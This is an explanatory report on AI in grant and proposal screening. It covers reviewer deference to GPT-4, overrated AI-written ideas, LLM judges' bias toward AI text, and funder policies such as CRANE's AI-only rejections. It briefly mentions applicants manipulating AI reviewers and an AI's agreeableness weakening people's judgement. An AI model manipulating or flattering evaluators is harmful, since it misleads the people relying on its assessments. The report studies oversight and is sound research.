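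**Deciding first.** Several MIT Solve screeners said they would have preferred to form their own opinion before seeing GPT-4's. Some evidence supports this kind of design. *To Trust or to Think* (Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people that tested three ways of making them think before accepting an AI's suggestion. One asked for their own decision first, another made them wait for the suggestion, and the third showed it only on request. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with simply showing people the AI's explanations. How well they worked depended partly on how motivated people were to think.

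No comparable result exists for innovation proposals. Scoring a proposal before seeing the AI's recommendation takes more time, and may make reviewers too slow to change their scores afterwards. Its main advantage is that the funder gets independent scores from the reviewer and the AI, which it can average, compare with later outcomes, or use to see how far the AI changes reviewers' minds. The funder keeps this advantage even if reviewers then defer to the AI, as long as it records their first scores.

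**Showing criteria in sequence.** Reviewers usually see the AI's comments on every criterion at once. Innovation Growth Lab's *Zooming In or Panning Out?* describes a pilot by Cyrille Grumbach and Jacqueline Lane that compares this with showing recommendations about novelty and feasibility in separate stages. Separate stages might make the information easier to absorb, but could also change which proposals win. For example, reviewers who see feasibility first might reject a bold idea before considering its novelty. The researchers have not posted results.

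**Routing disagreements to people.** An organisation could replace one of two screeners with an AI and call in a second person only when the first person and the AI disagree. In the MIT Solve experiment, unaided screeners disagreed with GPT-4 on 46% of decisions, so the organisation would need about 1.46 human readings per proposal instead of two, or 27% fewer.

The drawback of that saving is that no second person would see the proposals that GPT-4 and one person both rejected, which would account for 23% of decisions. GPT-4 and the screeners agreed only slightly more often than chance, which suggests that at least one of them wasn't very accurate, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between two accurate judges would be. A sensible version would send a random sample of the joint rejections to another reviewer. It would also hide from the second reviewer which verdict came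 from the AI, since a reviewer who knew might side with it. This is a calculation from the experiment's figures, and Lane and colleagues did not test such a system.

Lane and colleagues distinguish between AI as a "ghost evaluator", which supplies the verdict, and AI as a "sounding board", which the reviewer can question and argue with. A sounding board might ask, "What evidence is there that clinics would pay for this?" and leave the answer to the reviewer. Their experiment couldn't test the sounding-board approach because GPT-4's verdicts and reasons were fixed in advance. According to Okoone, the researchers propose in the newest version to test systems that give reasons both for and against a proposal, disclose when the model is uncertain, or explicitly invite disagreement, but there are no results yet.

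Questions can also bias people. An AI that asks five questions about a proposal's weaknesses and none about its strengths will probably lower the score, much as GPT-4's reasons did. The *Strategy Science* experiment also suggests that more discussion with an LLM can change how people think without making them more accurate.

A funder can test any of these designs before relying on it. As Okoone suggests, it could include known AI mistakes in the reviewers' work and count how many they catch. For example, it could show reviewers recommendations to reject 20 proposals that experts consider strong, with and without reasons, and compare the results. The test would also need to include correct recommendations, because a reviewer who overrules everything would catch every mistake. The results should not affect any proposal's funding. If reviewers accept nearly all of the bad recommendations, requiring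 a person to approve each rejection provides very little protection.

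## Judging proposals that were written with AI

Applicants, too, use AI to write proposals and sometimes to come up with the ideas in them. If AI improves the look of a proposal more than the project behind it, reviewers may fund the wrong projects. The most direct check is to carry out both AI and human ideas and compare the results with what reviewers expected.

### Carrying the ideas out

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this with ideas for research on language models. In an earlier study, experts and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, proposed projects on seven topics, such as reducing social bias in models' answers. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from gave the AI ideas higher scores.

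For the follow-up, 43 researchers named the topics they could work on, and each received a randomly chosen idea on one of them. Experts had written 19 of the ideas and the AI system 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details, such as which data to use, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing the source of the ideas. Each project received four or five reviews.

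| Average score out of 10 | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The overall score of the AI ideas fell by 1.35 points more than that of the experts' ideas, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004). The experts' ideas finished 0.56 points ahead, but that gap is not significant (p = 0.18). Treating the 181 reviews as independent makes it significant, but reviews of the same project aren't independent, so the comparison of 43 ideas is more reliable.

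The trial is good evidence that reviewers overrated AI ideas on paper relative to human ones, but weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse, because 0.79 of the extra 1.35 points only cancelled the AI ideas' initial lead.

Some of the fall may come from how the AI ideas were selected. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the AI system generated many ideas before the selection, while each person contributed one. Picking the most impressive of many ideas tends to favour those that look better than they are, which are then likely to disappoint. Applicants can do the same by asking an LLM for 50 projects and submitting the one that sounds best.

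Differences in effort probably don't explain much. The researchers spent fewer hours on the AI ideas (94 on average, compared with 113), but reviewers rated the code in both groups as equally good and the projects as about equally faithful to the original ideas.

### What reviewers missed on paper

Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that this was hard to predict. Once there were results, almost all reviewers considered them, and some methods were little better than simple alternatives. For example, an AI idea for making a model more empathetic did not clearly improve on just asking it to be empathetic.

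When reviewers saw the results, they also noticed missing comparisons with established methods, unsuitable measures of success and high computing costs. They could in principle have found these problems when reading the ideas, but had rarely mentioned them then.

The AI system was also worse at planning work that people could do in three months. One of its ideas was to recruit native speakers and cultural experts to judge a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an LLM as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human judges. This happened to six of the 24 AI ideas and none of the experts' ideas. Leaving out those six did not change the main findings, so over-ambitious plans explain only a small part of the fall.

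Most scores given before execution correlated only weakly with those given after it. For the AI ideas, excitement scores before and after execution had a moderate negative correlation. Reviewers' enthusiasm for a written idea was therefore a poor guide to the finished project, though these correlations are imprecise because there were so few projects. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, and reviewers in chemistry or engineering may be better at spotting an unworkable plan.

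### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with a newer model. A related study, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), asked Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to improve two machine-learning programs. The models also wrote the code to test their ideas and saw the results of earlier attempts before proposing more.

One task was to train a small model to solve maths problems. The best idea raised its accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course. The other task was to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The best AI idea cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was about 2.1 minutes.

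These models could produce ideas that worked, at least when they could test hundreds and keep the best. The study doesn't show whether reviewers still overrate AI ideas before they are tested, because it didn't compare the ideas' results with reviewers' expectations.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals from six newer LLMs with human researchers' papers. The proposals scored 11 points lower overall, mainly because of weaknesses in execution. The execution gap was 8 points for proposals that matched a human idea and 15 points for those that didn't. The more unusual AI proposals may have been less workable, or reviewers may have been harsher on unfamiliar ideas. Papers also have an advantage because researchers write them after finding out what works.

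LLMs have improved so much since 2024 that the size of the fall in the original trial is probably a poor guide to proposals written with current models. But reviewers can still make the mistake of assuming that an untested method will work, whoever proposed it.

### When good writing stops being a signal

Reviewers may treat a carefully written proposal as a sign of a capable applicant. Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling explains why this can be reasonable. Suppose a convincing proposal takes a capable team 40 hours to write and a weak team 120 hours, and the chance of funding is worth 80 hours of work to either. Only the capable team will write one, so a reviewer who receives a convincing proposal can infer that the team is capable. If an LLM reduces the work to five hours for both teams, both will submit convincing proposals, and the reviewer can no longer tell them apart by their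 writing.

This seems to have happened on Freelancer.com, where people apply for short jobs with a written proposal and a price. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied the site's coding jobs. Before LLMs, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely to the job improved a coder's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Closer tailoring also predicted that the coder would complete the job successfully. After LLMs became common, tailoring no longer predicted success, and employers valued it much less.

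Galdin and Silbert estimate that if written applications revealed nothing about ability, employers would hire the most able fifth of coders 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The estimate comes from a model of the market before LLMs, not from observed hiring. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that after a hiring site introduced an AI writing tool, the correlation between how well applications were tailored to the job and employers' replies fell by 52%. Employers relied more on applicants' work histories.

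Scientific papers show a similar change. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that authors post before publication. Longer sentences and words went with a higher chance of reaching a journal or conference among papers written without LLMs, but a lower chance among papers that appeared to have LLM help. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. The data end in mid-2024, and the researchers inferred AI use from the wording of abstracts, so they may have missed authors who edited the AI's text heavily.

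Evidence from grants is more mixed. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses confidential proposals, including rejected ones, from two large American universities. It compares proposals by the same researchers with different estimated levels of AI use. At the NIH, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use was associated with a success rate about 4 percentage points higher. The National Science Foundation showed no significant difference. Among funded NIH projects, higher AI use was also associated with about 5% more papers in the first year or two, but no clear increase in highly cited ones.

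Proposals with more AI use were also more similar to projects the same agency had funded the previous year. Wording probably doesn't fully explain this, because older abstracts stayed about as distinctive after an LLM rewrote them. Researchers may use AI more for their conventional projects. But if AI makes ideas more conventional, funders could receive better-written proposals but fewer unusual ones, which would do more harm than good if most of the value comes from rare successes.

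An experiment can separate the effect of AI from the choice to use it. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, 343 people wrote job applications or start-up pitches in a field they knew and in one they didn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Then 801 people with hiring or investing experience, who knew whether ChatGPT had been available, estimated the chance that each writer was an expert.

The paper reports that ChatGPT made evaluators 4–9% less accurate, but this probably overstates the harm. The figures come from the evaluators' uncertainty and the logarithm of their squared errors. Their average squared error rose only from 0.304 to 0.307, which could easily be chance. With ChatGPT, evaluators gave fewer confident answers, both right and wrong. They also judged poorly with or without ChatGPT. Half of the writers were experts, so answering 50% every time would have given a lower average squared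 error, 0.25.

ChatGPT may have helped evaluators judge writers from countries where English isn't the main language more accurately. It improved experts' pitches more than non-experts' in that group, perhaps because experts knew what to ask for. A ban on AI writing could therefore make some good applicants harder to recognize.

Funders also need to be careful about what reviewers rely on instead of writing quality. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that reviewers may give more weight to authors' reputations and institutions. That would favour established applicants. Investors in the French venture capital data already seem to give too much weight to elite degrees.

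### Generating ideas and choosing among them

An experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble suggests that AI can also help people develop better ideas. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes how 791 professionals spent a day in 2024 working on real product problems from their own business units. They worked alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts rated the solutions without knowing who had used AI.

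Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two without it. AI also led commercial and technical staff to propose similar kinds of solution, whereas without it each group tended to stick to its own speciality.

Participants first produced five ideas, then chose one to develop. AI raised the average quality of the five without reducing the gap between the best and the worst. But people who used AI picked their best idea less often, about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI and 20% for a random choice. The ideas they chose were still better on average because they had better ones to choose from.

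The researchers suggest that AI's tendency to agree with people may have weakened their judgement, or that people understand an idea less well when they didn't fully develop it themselves. They also conclude that human judgement remains valuable for selecting ideas, but no group had AI make the choice, so the experiment can't show whether people choose better than AI. The results do give companies a reason to have someone else choose among ideas that an employee has developed with AI.

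The raters also judged written solutions rather than finished products. Solutions by individuals with AI were roughly 890 words long, compared with 380 for individuals without it. If the raters rewarded detail, some of the improvement could disappear once anyone tried to make the products, just as the lead held by AI ideas disappeared in the trial by Si and colleagues.

### Bias for and against AI text

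LLM judges often prefer text that an LLM wrote. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) tested this by giving models a human and an AI description of the same item and asking them to choose. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data from its published version, which covered five models from 2024 or earlier. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. For scientific abstracts, which are closer to grant proposals, the models chose the AI version about 61% of the time on average.

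Żatuchin's results suggest that using a different model from the one applicants use would do little to avoid this bias, because the models showed no clear extra preference for their own writing (an estimated 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from -0.8 to 4.6). The order of the descriptions mattered much more. In a typical run, about 40% of the choices between two descriptions depended on which came first, so a funder that uses an LLM to compare proposals should show it each pair in both orders.

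Other tests have compared LLM judges with people:

| Study | What people preferred | What the LLM judge preferred |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM-REVal* (2025), research papers | Human papers in 57% of judgements, AI papers in 33% | AI papers |
| *LitReview Arena* (2026), literature reviews | Human drafts | GPT-5.2's drafts, by a very wide margin |
| *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), stories | Little difference in most qualities | AI stories |

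The *LLM-REVal* figures come from only 15 pairs of papers, which the researchers picked because the LLM judges had favoured the AI version most strongly. These results show that the judges can be badly wrong, but not how often. In *LitReview Arena*, the LLM judge agreed moderately well with experts about whether a review covered the right literature, but much less about the quality of its analysis. This fits the evidence that LLMs are better at checking what a proposal contains than at judging its merits.

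Irrelevant details can affect an LLM's score. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that changing only a document's filename shifted scores slightly. A funder can easily give every file a neutral name, but a preference for AI prose is harder to remove. To measure that preference, the funder could have an LLM rewrite some old proposals without changing their content, then compare the scores of the two versions. Applicants may also try to manipulate an AI reviewer, and *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports that such tools are vulnerable.

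People can also be biased in the other direction and mark work down because AI helped to make it. There is less evidence of this for proposals. The evaluators in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* rated pitches written with ChatGPT slightly higher for quality, but on average they put the chance that the writer was an expert at 45% whether or not the writer had used ChatGPT. This was sensible, because ChatGPT had improved the writing without making anyone more expert. To test for bias, researchers could show the same proposal to two groups and tell only one that AI had helped to write it.

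Such a bias could also explain part of the result for scientific papers. Kusumegi and colleagues measured quality by reviewers' scores and by whether papers were published. If reviewers disliked prose that sounded like an LLM's, even good research would get lower scores and be published less often.

Reviewers who penalise suspected AI use will also penalise some people who didn't use it. In *IdeaTaste*, reviewers flagged 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, but also 39% of the human papers. In a pool with equal numbers of each, nearly a third of the flagged documents would be human papers, although some of their authors may have used AI for the writing.

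### Testing the substance

If AI makes good writing easy to produce, funders can look for evidence that is harder to produce. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), an essay on research funding, warns that continuing to reward polish will lead applicants to compete on presentation instead of substance. Evaluators in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* seemed to recognise the problem, as they were willing to pay about $39 for further checks on a writer who could use ChatGPT and $37 for checks on one who could not. When asked which checks they preferred, employers most often chose interviews and investors market research.

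Interviews test whether applicants understand their own proposals. An interviewer can ask why they rejected an obvious alternative, or what result would make them abandon the project. Half-hour interviews with three reviewers would take 900 reviewer-hours for 600 applicants, but only 90 for a shortlist of 60. The shortlist would still depend on the written proposals, though, and interviews bring back the risk of trusting applicants because they sound confident. Agreeing the questions and scoring rules in advance would at least make the answers easier to compare.

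**Prototypes** test whether the idea works. AI is making some of them easier to build too, especially in software. For one task in the 2026 study by Si and colleagues, the two Claude models turned more than 90% of their own ideas into experiments that ran. A working demonstration is therefore weaker evidence of an applicant's skill than it used to be, but it can still be good evidence for the idea if reviewers test it on cases the applicant hasn't seen.

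**Small first-stage grants** pay applicants to answer the most important open question before the funder commits more money. As a rough guide to the cost, the ideation–execution trial paid researchers $20 an hour and a $600 bonus, or about $2,660 for an average project, plus computing costs and about $210 for reviews. Projects of this size were enough to change reviewers' opinions of the AI ideas considerably. Most laboratory or engineering projects would cost far more.

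Suppose a funder has $10 million, enough for 20 grants of $500,000. It could instead give 60 applicants $25,000 each, then spend the remaining $8.5 million on 17 full grants. To match the value of 20 projects chosen from written proposals alone, the 17 would have to be worth about 18% more on average, ignoring any value from the small projects that go no further. The funder would see early results from 60 projects instead of 20, including some its reviewers had doubted, which would help it learn how good their judgement was.

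The first stage needs a specific test, agreed before the work starts. For example, a materials project might have to show that a compound survives heating. Counting early papers would be a poor substitute, because the NIH projects with more AI use produced more papers but did not clearly produce more highly cited ones. Some basic research has no decisive test that can be done in a few months, and requiring one would push applicants towards projects with quick answers.

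## How funders use AI in selection, and why some require a human decision

Interviews and small first-stage grants take time, which funders are already short of because applications are rising quickly. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, applications rose by 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships and by 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. If the number of awards stays the same, a 142% rise cuts a 15% success rate to about 6% and requires 2.4 times as many reviews.

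Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, the researchers who drew attention to these rises, link them partly to AI, but AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes the EPSRC, rose by more than 80% in seven years. That period began before LLMs could write a usable proposal. Salmon (2026), in *The challenges of grant assessment reform*, adds that tighter funding puts researchers and universities under more pressure to win grants. Even if funders could enforce a ban on applicants using AI, application numbers would therefore not return to their old level.

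### What funders let AI do

Funders have responded with very different rules. The table includes CRANE, a British cybersecurity research network that UKRI supports, and the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of basic research.

| Funder | Role of AI | Who makes early rejections |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Solve | Sorts applications into pass, fail and human review | The AI tool or staff |
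| "la Caixa" Foundation | Flags proposals that look weak | Two people, after a flag |
| CRANE | Rejected half the applications to a 2026 call | The AI tool, until CRANE agreed to a new review |
| UKRI | Will judge past applications in a trial | People |
| ERC | Can help reviewers with language and background searches | People |
| NIH | Reviewers may not use generative AI to analyse applications | People |

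**MIT Solve** began letting AI make real screening decisions in 2025, after its experiment with GPT-4. The new tool estimated each application's chance of passing the first screening and sorted it into "pass", "fail" or "to review". Staff decided only the applications marked "to review". MIT Solve received more than 2,900 applications that year, which would have taken over 190 hours to screen by hand. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that the tool halved this time. That is a saving of about 95 hours, or two and a half weeks of one person's work, and it suggests that the tool decided roughly half of the applications on its own.

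MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that staff then audited 80 of the tool's pass and fail decisions and agreed with 70. In eight of the other ten, the tool had passed an application that people failed, a mistake that later reviewers can correct. In the remaining two, it had failed an application that people passed. When staff looked again, they decided that the tool had been right about one. The other should have passed, but they didn't think it would have reached the semifinals.

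MIT Solve reports one wrongful rejection among 80 decisions, but not how many of the 80 were rejections. If half were, the error rate would be 1 in 40, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 13%. To learn how often its tool wrongly rejects proposals, a funder needs to audit a few hundred rejections.

People rejected most of the applications marked "to review", from 59% of those on economic prosperity to 73% of those on health. Only 3% of the applications marked "to review" reached the semifinals and fewer than 1% became finalists or winners, so MIT Solve is considering letting the tool reject more. But if there were about 1,450 of these applications, 3% would be about 44 semifinalists, including up to 14 finalists or winners. Rejecting only the applications with the lowest estimated chances would be safer, since those that staff advanced had higher estimates on average.

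The "la Caixa" Foundation lets its algorithms flag proposals but not reject them. In one round, the algorithms flagged 122 of 714 applications. Two people read each flagged application, and they reinstated 46 and rejected 76, according to *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. The foundation sent the other 638 to specialists and funded 34. Each proposal sent to specialists gets three detailed reviews, so rejecting 76 early avoided 228 detailed reviews but required 244 quick readings.

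The readers overruled 38% of the flags, so they did more than approve a list. It is less clear whether they were right. If the reinstated proposals had done as well as the rest, two or three of the 46 would have won funding. The foundation could easily check in its records how many did.

**CRANE** went much further in using AI, with much less money at stake. Its call offered about £580,000 in total and up to £50,000 per project. In the call document, CRANE (2026) told applicants that it might use AI "in initial assessment", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that panel members would make the final ranking decisions. The call closed on 31 July 2026, and CRANE hoped to announce results by 11 September. On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half of the applications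 before anyone read them. CRANE agreed to reassess all the applications after a backlash from academics, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

CRANE may have literally kept its promises, because a proposal rejected by AI had no reviews for anyone to be accountable for and never reached the final ranking. But the same document told applicants that reviewers and panel members would assess applications against seven criteria, so applicants had good reason to expect a person to read their work. One of the call's research topics was how to avoid automation bias and keep meaningful human control.

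CRANE did not specify in the call which of the seven criteria the AI would apply. They range from largely objective ones, such as fit with the call, to subjective ones, such as novelty. It also isn't clear from CRANE's own pages whether the second review reversed any decisions. In early December 2026, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* listed the call as closed and mentioned neither the triage nor the reassessment. Comparing the two sets of decisions would help other funders, because people will have judged the proposals that the AI rejected, which rarely happens when a tool rejects automatically.

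**UKRI** had announced eight measures to speed up its decisions two weeks before the CRANE story. Its chief executive, Ian Chapman, promised to keep "expert human judgement at the heart of every decision", according to UKRI. Only one of the measures has AI assess applications, and it starts with a retrospective trial that compares what AI would have concluded about past applications with what UKRI decided. The other seven are:

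- limits on applications where UKRI expects high demand;
- larger and longer grants for government priorities;
- more freedom for programme directors to choose how to assess proposals;
- interviews or other in-person checks for riskier awards;
- more reviewing by fellow applicants;
- a first sorting by UKRI staff, who could reject applications;
- a trial of weighted scores for excellence and strategic aims.

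The retrospective trial can't harm applicants, but it measures agreement with past decisions, not whether those decisions were right. Data leakage is also a risk, because UKRI publishes details of the projects it funds and a recent model may have been trained on them. UKRI would learn more if it also asked new reviewers to read the proposals on which the AI and the original panel disagreed, without telling them which verdict was the AI's.

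Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a smaller evaluation by a funder of social research. The evaluation found that AI could support decisions comparable to those of human reviewers, at a tenth of the cost and four months earlier. The funder receives about 70 letters of interest a year and shortlists about 15, so one round provides little evidence about rare mistakes.

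Having applicants review each other's proposals may be a better way to save time. In a UKRI pilot, it cut the time between the deadline and the decision by 53–65%, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. It also copes well with rising demand, because every extra application brings an extra reviewer. But applicants can gain by marking down their rivals, and busy ones may give the work to an LLM without saying so.

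Limits on applications create a different problem because universities must then decide which proposals to submit. Salmon cites an earlier review for UKRI warning that universities may select less thoroughly and have less experience of selecting proposals. UKRI would not see any good proposals that the universities rejected.

In December 2025, the Innovation and Research Caucus's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* recommended AI for administrative stages such as pre-screening and classifying applications, but not for peer review or final decisions. As CRANE's experience shows, "pre-screening" can mean anything from checking that a budget is attached to rejecting half of the applicants, which is a final decision for them.

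**The ERC** has the strictest rules of these funders. Its guidelines for reviewers, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), forbid sending any part of a proposal to an external AI tool, to protect confidentiality. Under a separate principle of "non-delegation", reviewers also may not use AI, even a private model on their own computer, to understand or evaluate a proposal. For example, they may not request a summary to avoid reading the whole proposal, an opinion on its methods, a first draft of the review or a check for anything important missing from the finished review. They may use AI to correct grammar, translate a review or search for background information if they reveal nothing confidential.

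Since June 2023, the NIH has barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. Its main concern was confidentiality, because nobody could be sure where an AI company would store an application or how the company would use it.

The ERC bars reviewers from asking AI what a review has missed. The ban also excludes the "sounding board" that Lane and colleagues suggest, in which AI questions a reviewer without giving a verdict. The ban would be hard to defend if the ERC's only aim were better reviews, but it makes more sense if reviewers have a duty to form the judgement themselves. The ERC will struggle to enforce it because a reviewer who uses a private model leaves little trace.

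### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

A funder might still want people to decide even if AI judged proposals better than people do. Better technology would remove only some of the reasons for this.

Confidentiality is the easiest concern to address, because it depends on where the proposal is sent rather than who judges it. The ERC allows reviewers to upload a proposal to their university's internal AI system if contracts prevent the provider from storing it, training on it or letting unauthorised people see it, but they may not use the system to evaluate it. A secure model could protect applicants better than a human reviewer, who often works in the same field and will remember a rival's idea.

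Public trust could also change as AI improves, particularly if funders publish trials before they use a tool. After losing trust, CRANE now has to review its applications again. But researchers don't always insist that a person pick the winners. In the New Zealand survey, most respondents favoured a lottery for Explorer Grants, and applicants to that scheme knew about the lottery in advance. Trust alone is a weak reason to require a human decision, because people can trust a bad process, and a person's approval may reassure applicants without making any decision better or fairer.

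To contest a decision, applicants need to know the reasons for it and be able to reach someone who can reverse it. EU data protection law gives people some protection against fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, often including a right to human intervention. It is debatable whether being refused a grant is significant enough to qualify.

A better AI could give applicants better reasons, but MIT Solve's tool sometimes made the right decision and explained it badly. For 53% of the applications that both the tool and people failed, people thought at least one of the reasons the tool chose was wrong. The most common errors concerned fit with the challenge and use of technology. Wagh and Hanna, in *The Future of Grant-Making*, had recommended AI for the first stage because it seemed most reliable on objective criteria, including fit with a funder's priorities. The longer explanations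 written by MIT Solve's tool did better. People judged 63% of them clear and accurate enough to send to applicants, but MIT Solve isn't ready to send them.

An applicant who is given the wrong reason for a rejection may challenge a point that made no difference, or spend months fixing it and fail again. Human reviewers also give poor reasons, so this isn't an argument for using people in every case. An AI could handle a first appeal, but the same model, or someone who relies on its summary, can't provide a real second opinion. Applicants would still need a judge who works independently of the original tool.

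Applicants may also feel that other researchers owe them a reading, since many have spent weeks on a proposal and review other people's in return. A more accurate AI would not satisfy this claim, because it is about who does the judging. However, checking for a missing budget does not require a researcher, and when UKRI lets its staff reject applications early, those applicants will lose their peer review even if no AI is used. The claim is strongest when a public funder judges scientific merit, whereas a venture firm has no similar obligation to the founders who approach it.

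However accurate AI becomes, someone also has to answer for how a funder spends public money. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* allows UKRI to bar a person from applying for funding, even indefinitely, for misconduct involving generative AI, but no comparable penalty would be meaningful for a model. Responsibility doesn't require a person to read every proposal, though. A director can answer for a screening tool as they would for an eligibility rule, as long as they chose the tool, know how often it goes wrong and can stop it.

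### Human checks that exist on paper

Requiring a person to make each decision doesn't guarantee that the person makes any difference. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. They follow bad advice from the algorithm, or overrule good advice for bad reasons. An agency can then use the promise of oversight to justify a flawed tool, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person overseeing the tool instead of on those who built or bought it.

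Suppose an AI tool rejects 300 of 600 proposals, and one programme officer has a working day to approve the rejections, or 90 seconds for each one. That may be enough time to read the AI's explanation, but reading a 4,000-word proposal, the longest that CRANE allowed, takes about 17 minutes. If the officer approves the rejection of an excellent proposal, the funder can truthfully state that a person made the decision, even though that person didn't have enough time to judge the proposal properly.

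Effective oversight would need at least four things:

- **Time.** The reviewer has to be able to read the proposal itself.
- **Information.** The reviewer needs to know what the tool was asked to judge, what material it had, and how often it has been wrong about similar proposals.
- **Authority.** The reviewer must be able to reverse the result. If agreeing takes one click but overruling takes a page of justification, most busy people will agree.
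- **Feedback.** The reviewer needs to find out which decisions were mistakes. The "la Caixa" readers could learn how the 46 reinstated proposals did, but not how the 76 rejected ones would have done. The foundation could send a few of those to specialists at random.

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then submit the evidence for both to public review. For a funder, this would mean publishing the results of a trial before the tool affects anyone's application. CRANE's applicants did not learn how much it had relied on AI until after the rejections.

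Much of Green's evidence comes from areas such as criminal justice, where officials used older algorithms. The "la Caixa" readers often overruled their system, which suggests that people can keep their independence when they have only 122 cases to read and know that their decision counts. Their record doesn't show whether they overruled it in the right cases. Green's criticism is therefore a reason to test human checks rather than assume they are all useless.

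A human check can also make someone responsible for a decision without making the decision more accurate. A reader who decides independently can explain and defend the choice, even if the AI would have been right slightly more often. An officer with 90 seconds to decide can't do that, so the check provides neither responsibility nor better accuracy.

### When many funders use the same model

An applicant who gets an unfair reviewer at one funder can try another, but this helps less if both funders use the same AI. Suppose three funders each wrongly reject 20% of good proposals. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will reject the same good proposal 0.8% of the time. If they use the same model with the same instructions and always get the same answer, all three will reject it 20% of the time.

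No single funder would notice this from its own error rate, which is 20% in both cases. The mistakes would also be harder to discover afterwards, because a proposal that every funder rejects for the same reason never gets the chance to succeed.

There is some evidence from hiring that the same people can be rejected repeatedly when organisations share a screening model. AI Directory summarises a Stanford-led study of 4 million job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all made through the assessment platform Pymetrics. Some employers used identical screening models, and the researchers found signs of "systemic rejection", in which applicants who failed one employer's test were more likely to fail another's. Repeated rejection alone doesn't prove a shared error, because an applicant might be unsuitable for both jobs. Research proposals also vary more than answers to a standard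 hiring test, so the findings may not apply to funding.

Funders might share errors even if they buy different models. Żatuchin found that LLMs from different companies show a similar preference for AI-written text. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*, Rees warns that AI writers and AI reviewers trained on the same work will end up measuring how well applicants imitate what funders rewarded before. A model trained on a funder's own archive can still copy past reviewers' biases. For instance, *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals*, which discusses the "la Caixa" pilot, notes that rewarding readable prose could disadvantage people who don't write in their first language.

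Human panels aren't independent either, because funders in the same field often ask the same specialists to review. If most of those specialists dislike very novel work, an applicant proposing it may meet the same objection everywhere. But reviewers rarely have exactly the same preferences, and although their disagreement makes each panel unreliable, it also gives an unusual proposal another chance elsewhere. A funder that replaces inconsistent reviewers with a consistent model may improve its own decisions while making the whole system worse at finding unusual proposals that deserve funding.

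Funders could measure this risk before it grows. Several of them could run their screening tools on the same old proposals, including some that experts now consider excellent, and count how many every tool rejects. If the overlap is large, they could use different criteria or have people read a random sample of rejections.

### Readiness and the worth of the question

AI may also change what funders look for. Since funders can no longer learn much about applicants from good writing, Rees and Wilsdon propose judging researchers and their teams more by their past and current work. They also suggest that AI could help shortlist applicants whose records are consistent with their applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*.

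Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, accept that this is a sensible response but worry about who would lose out. They compare two projects on AI-driven news systems. One would study a widely used system in English, with data, measures and early results already available. The other would study how such systems serve speakers of a small language, for which there is no dataset, no agreed measure of success and no partner in the news industry. A panel could reasonably find the first project more feasible. But if panels keep choosing on that basis, the lack of earlier research on the small language will prevent anyone from studying it.

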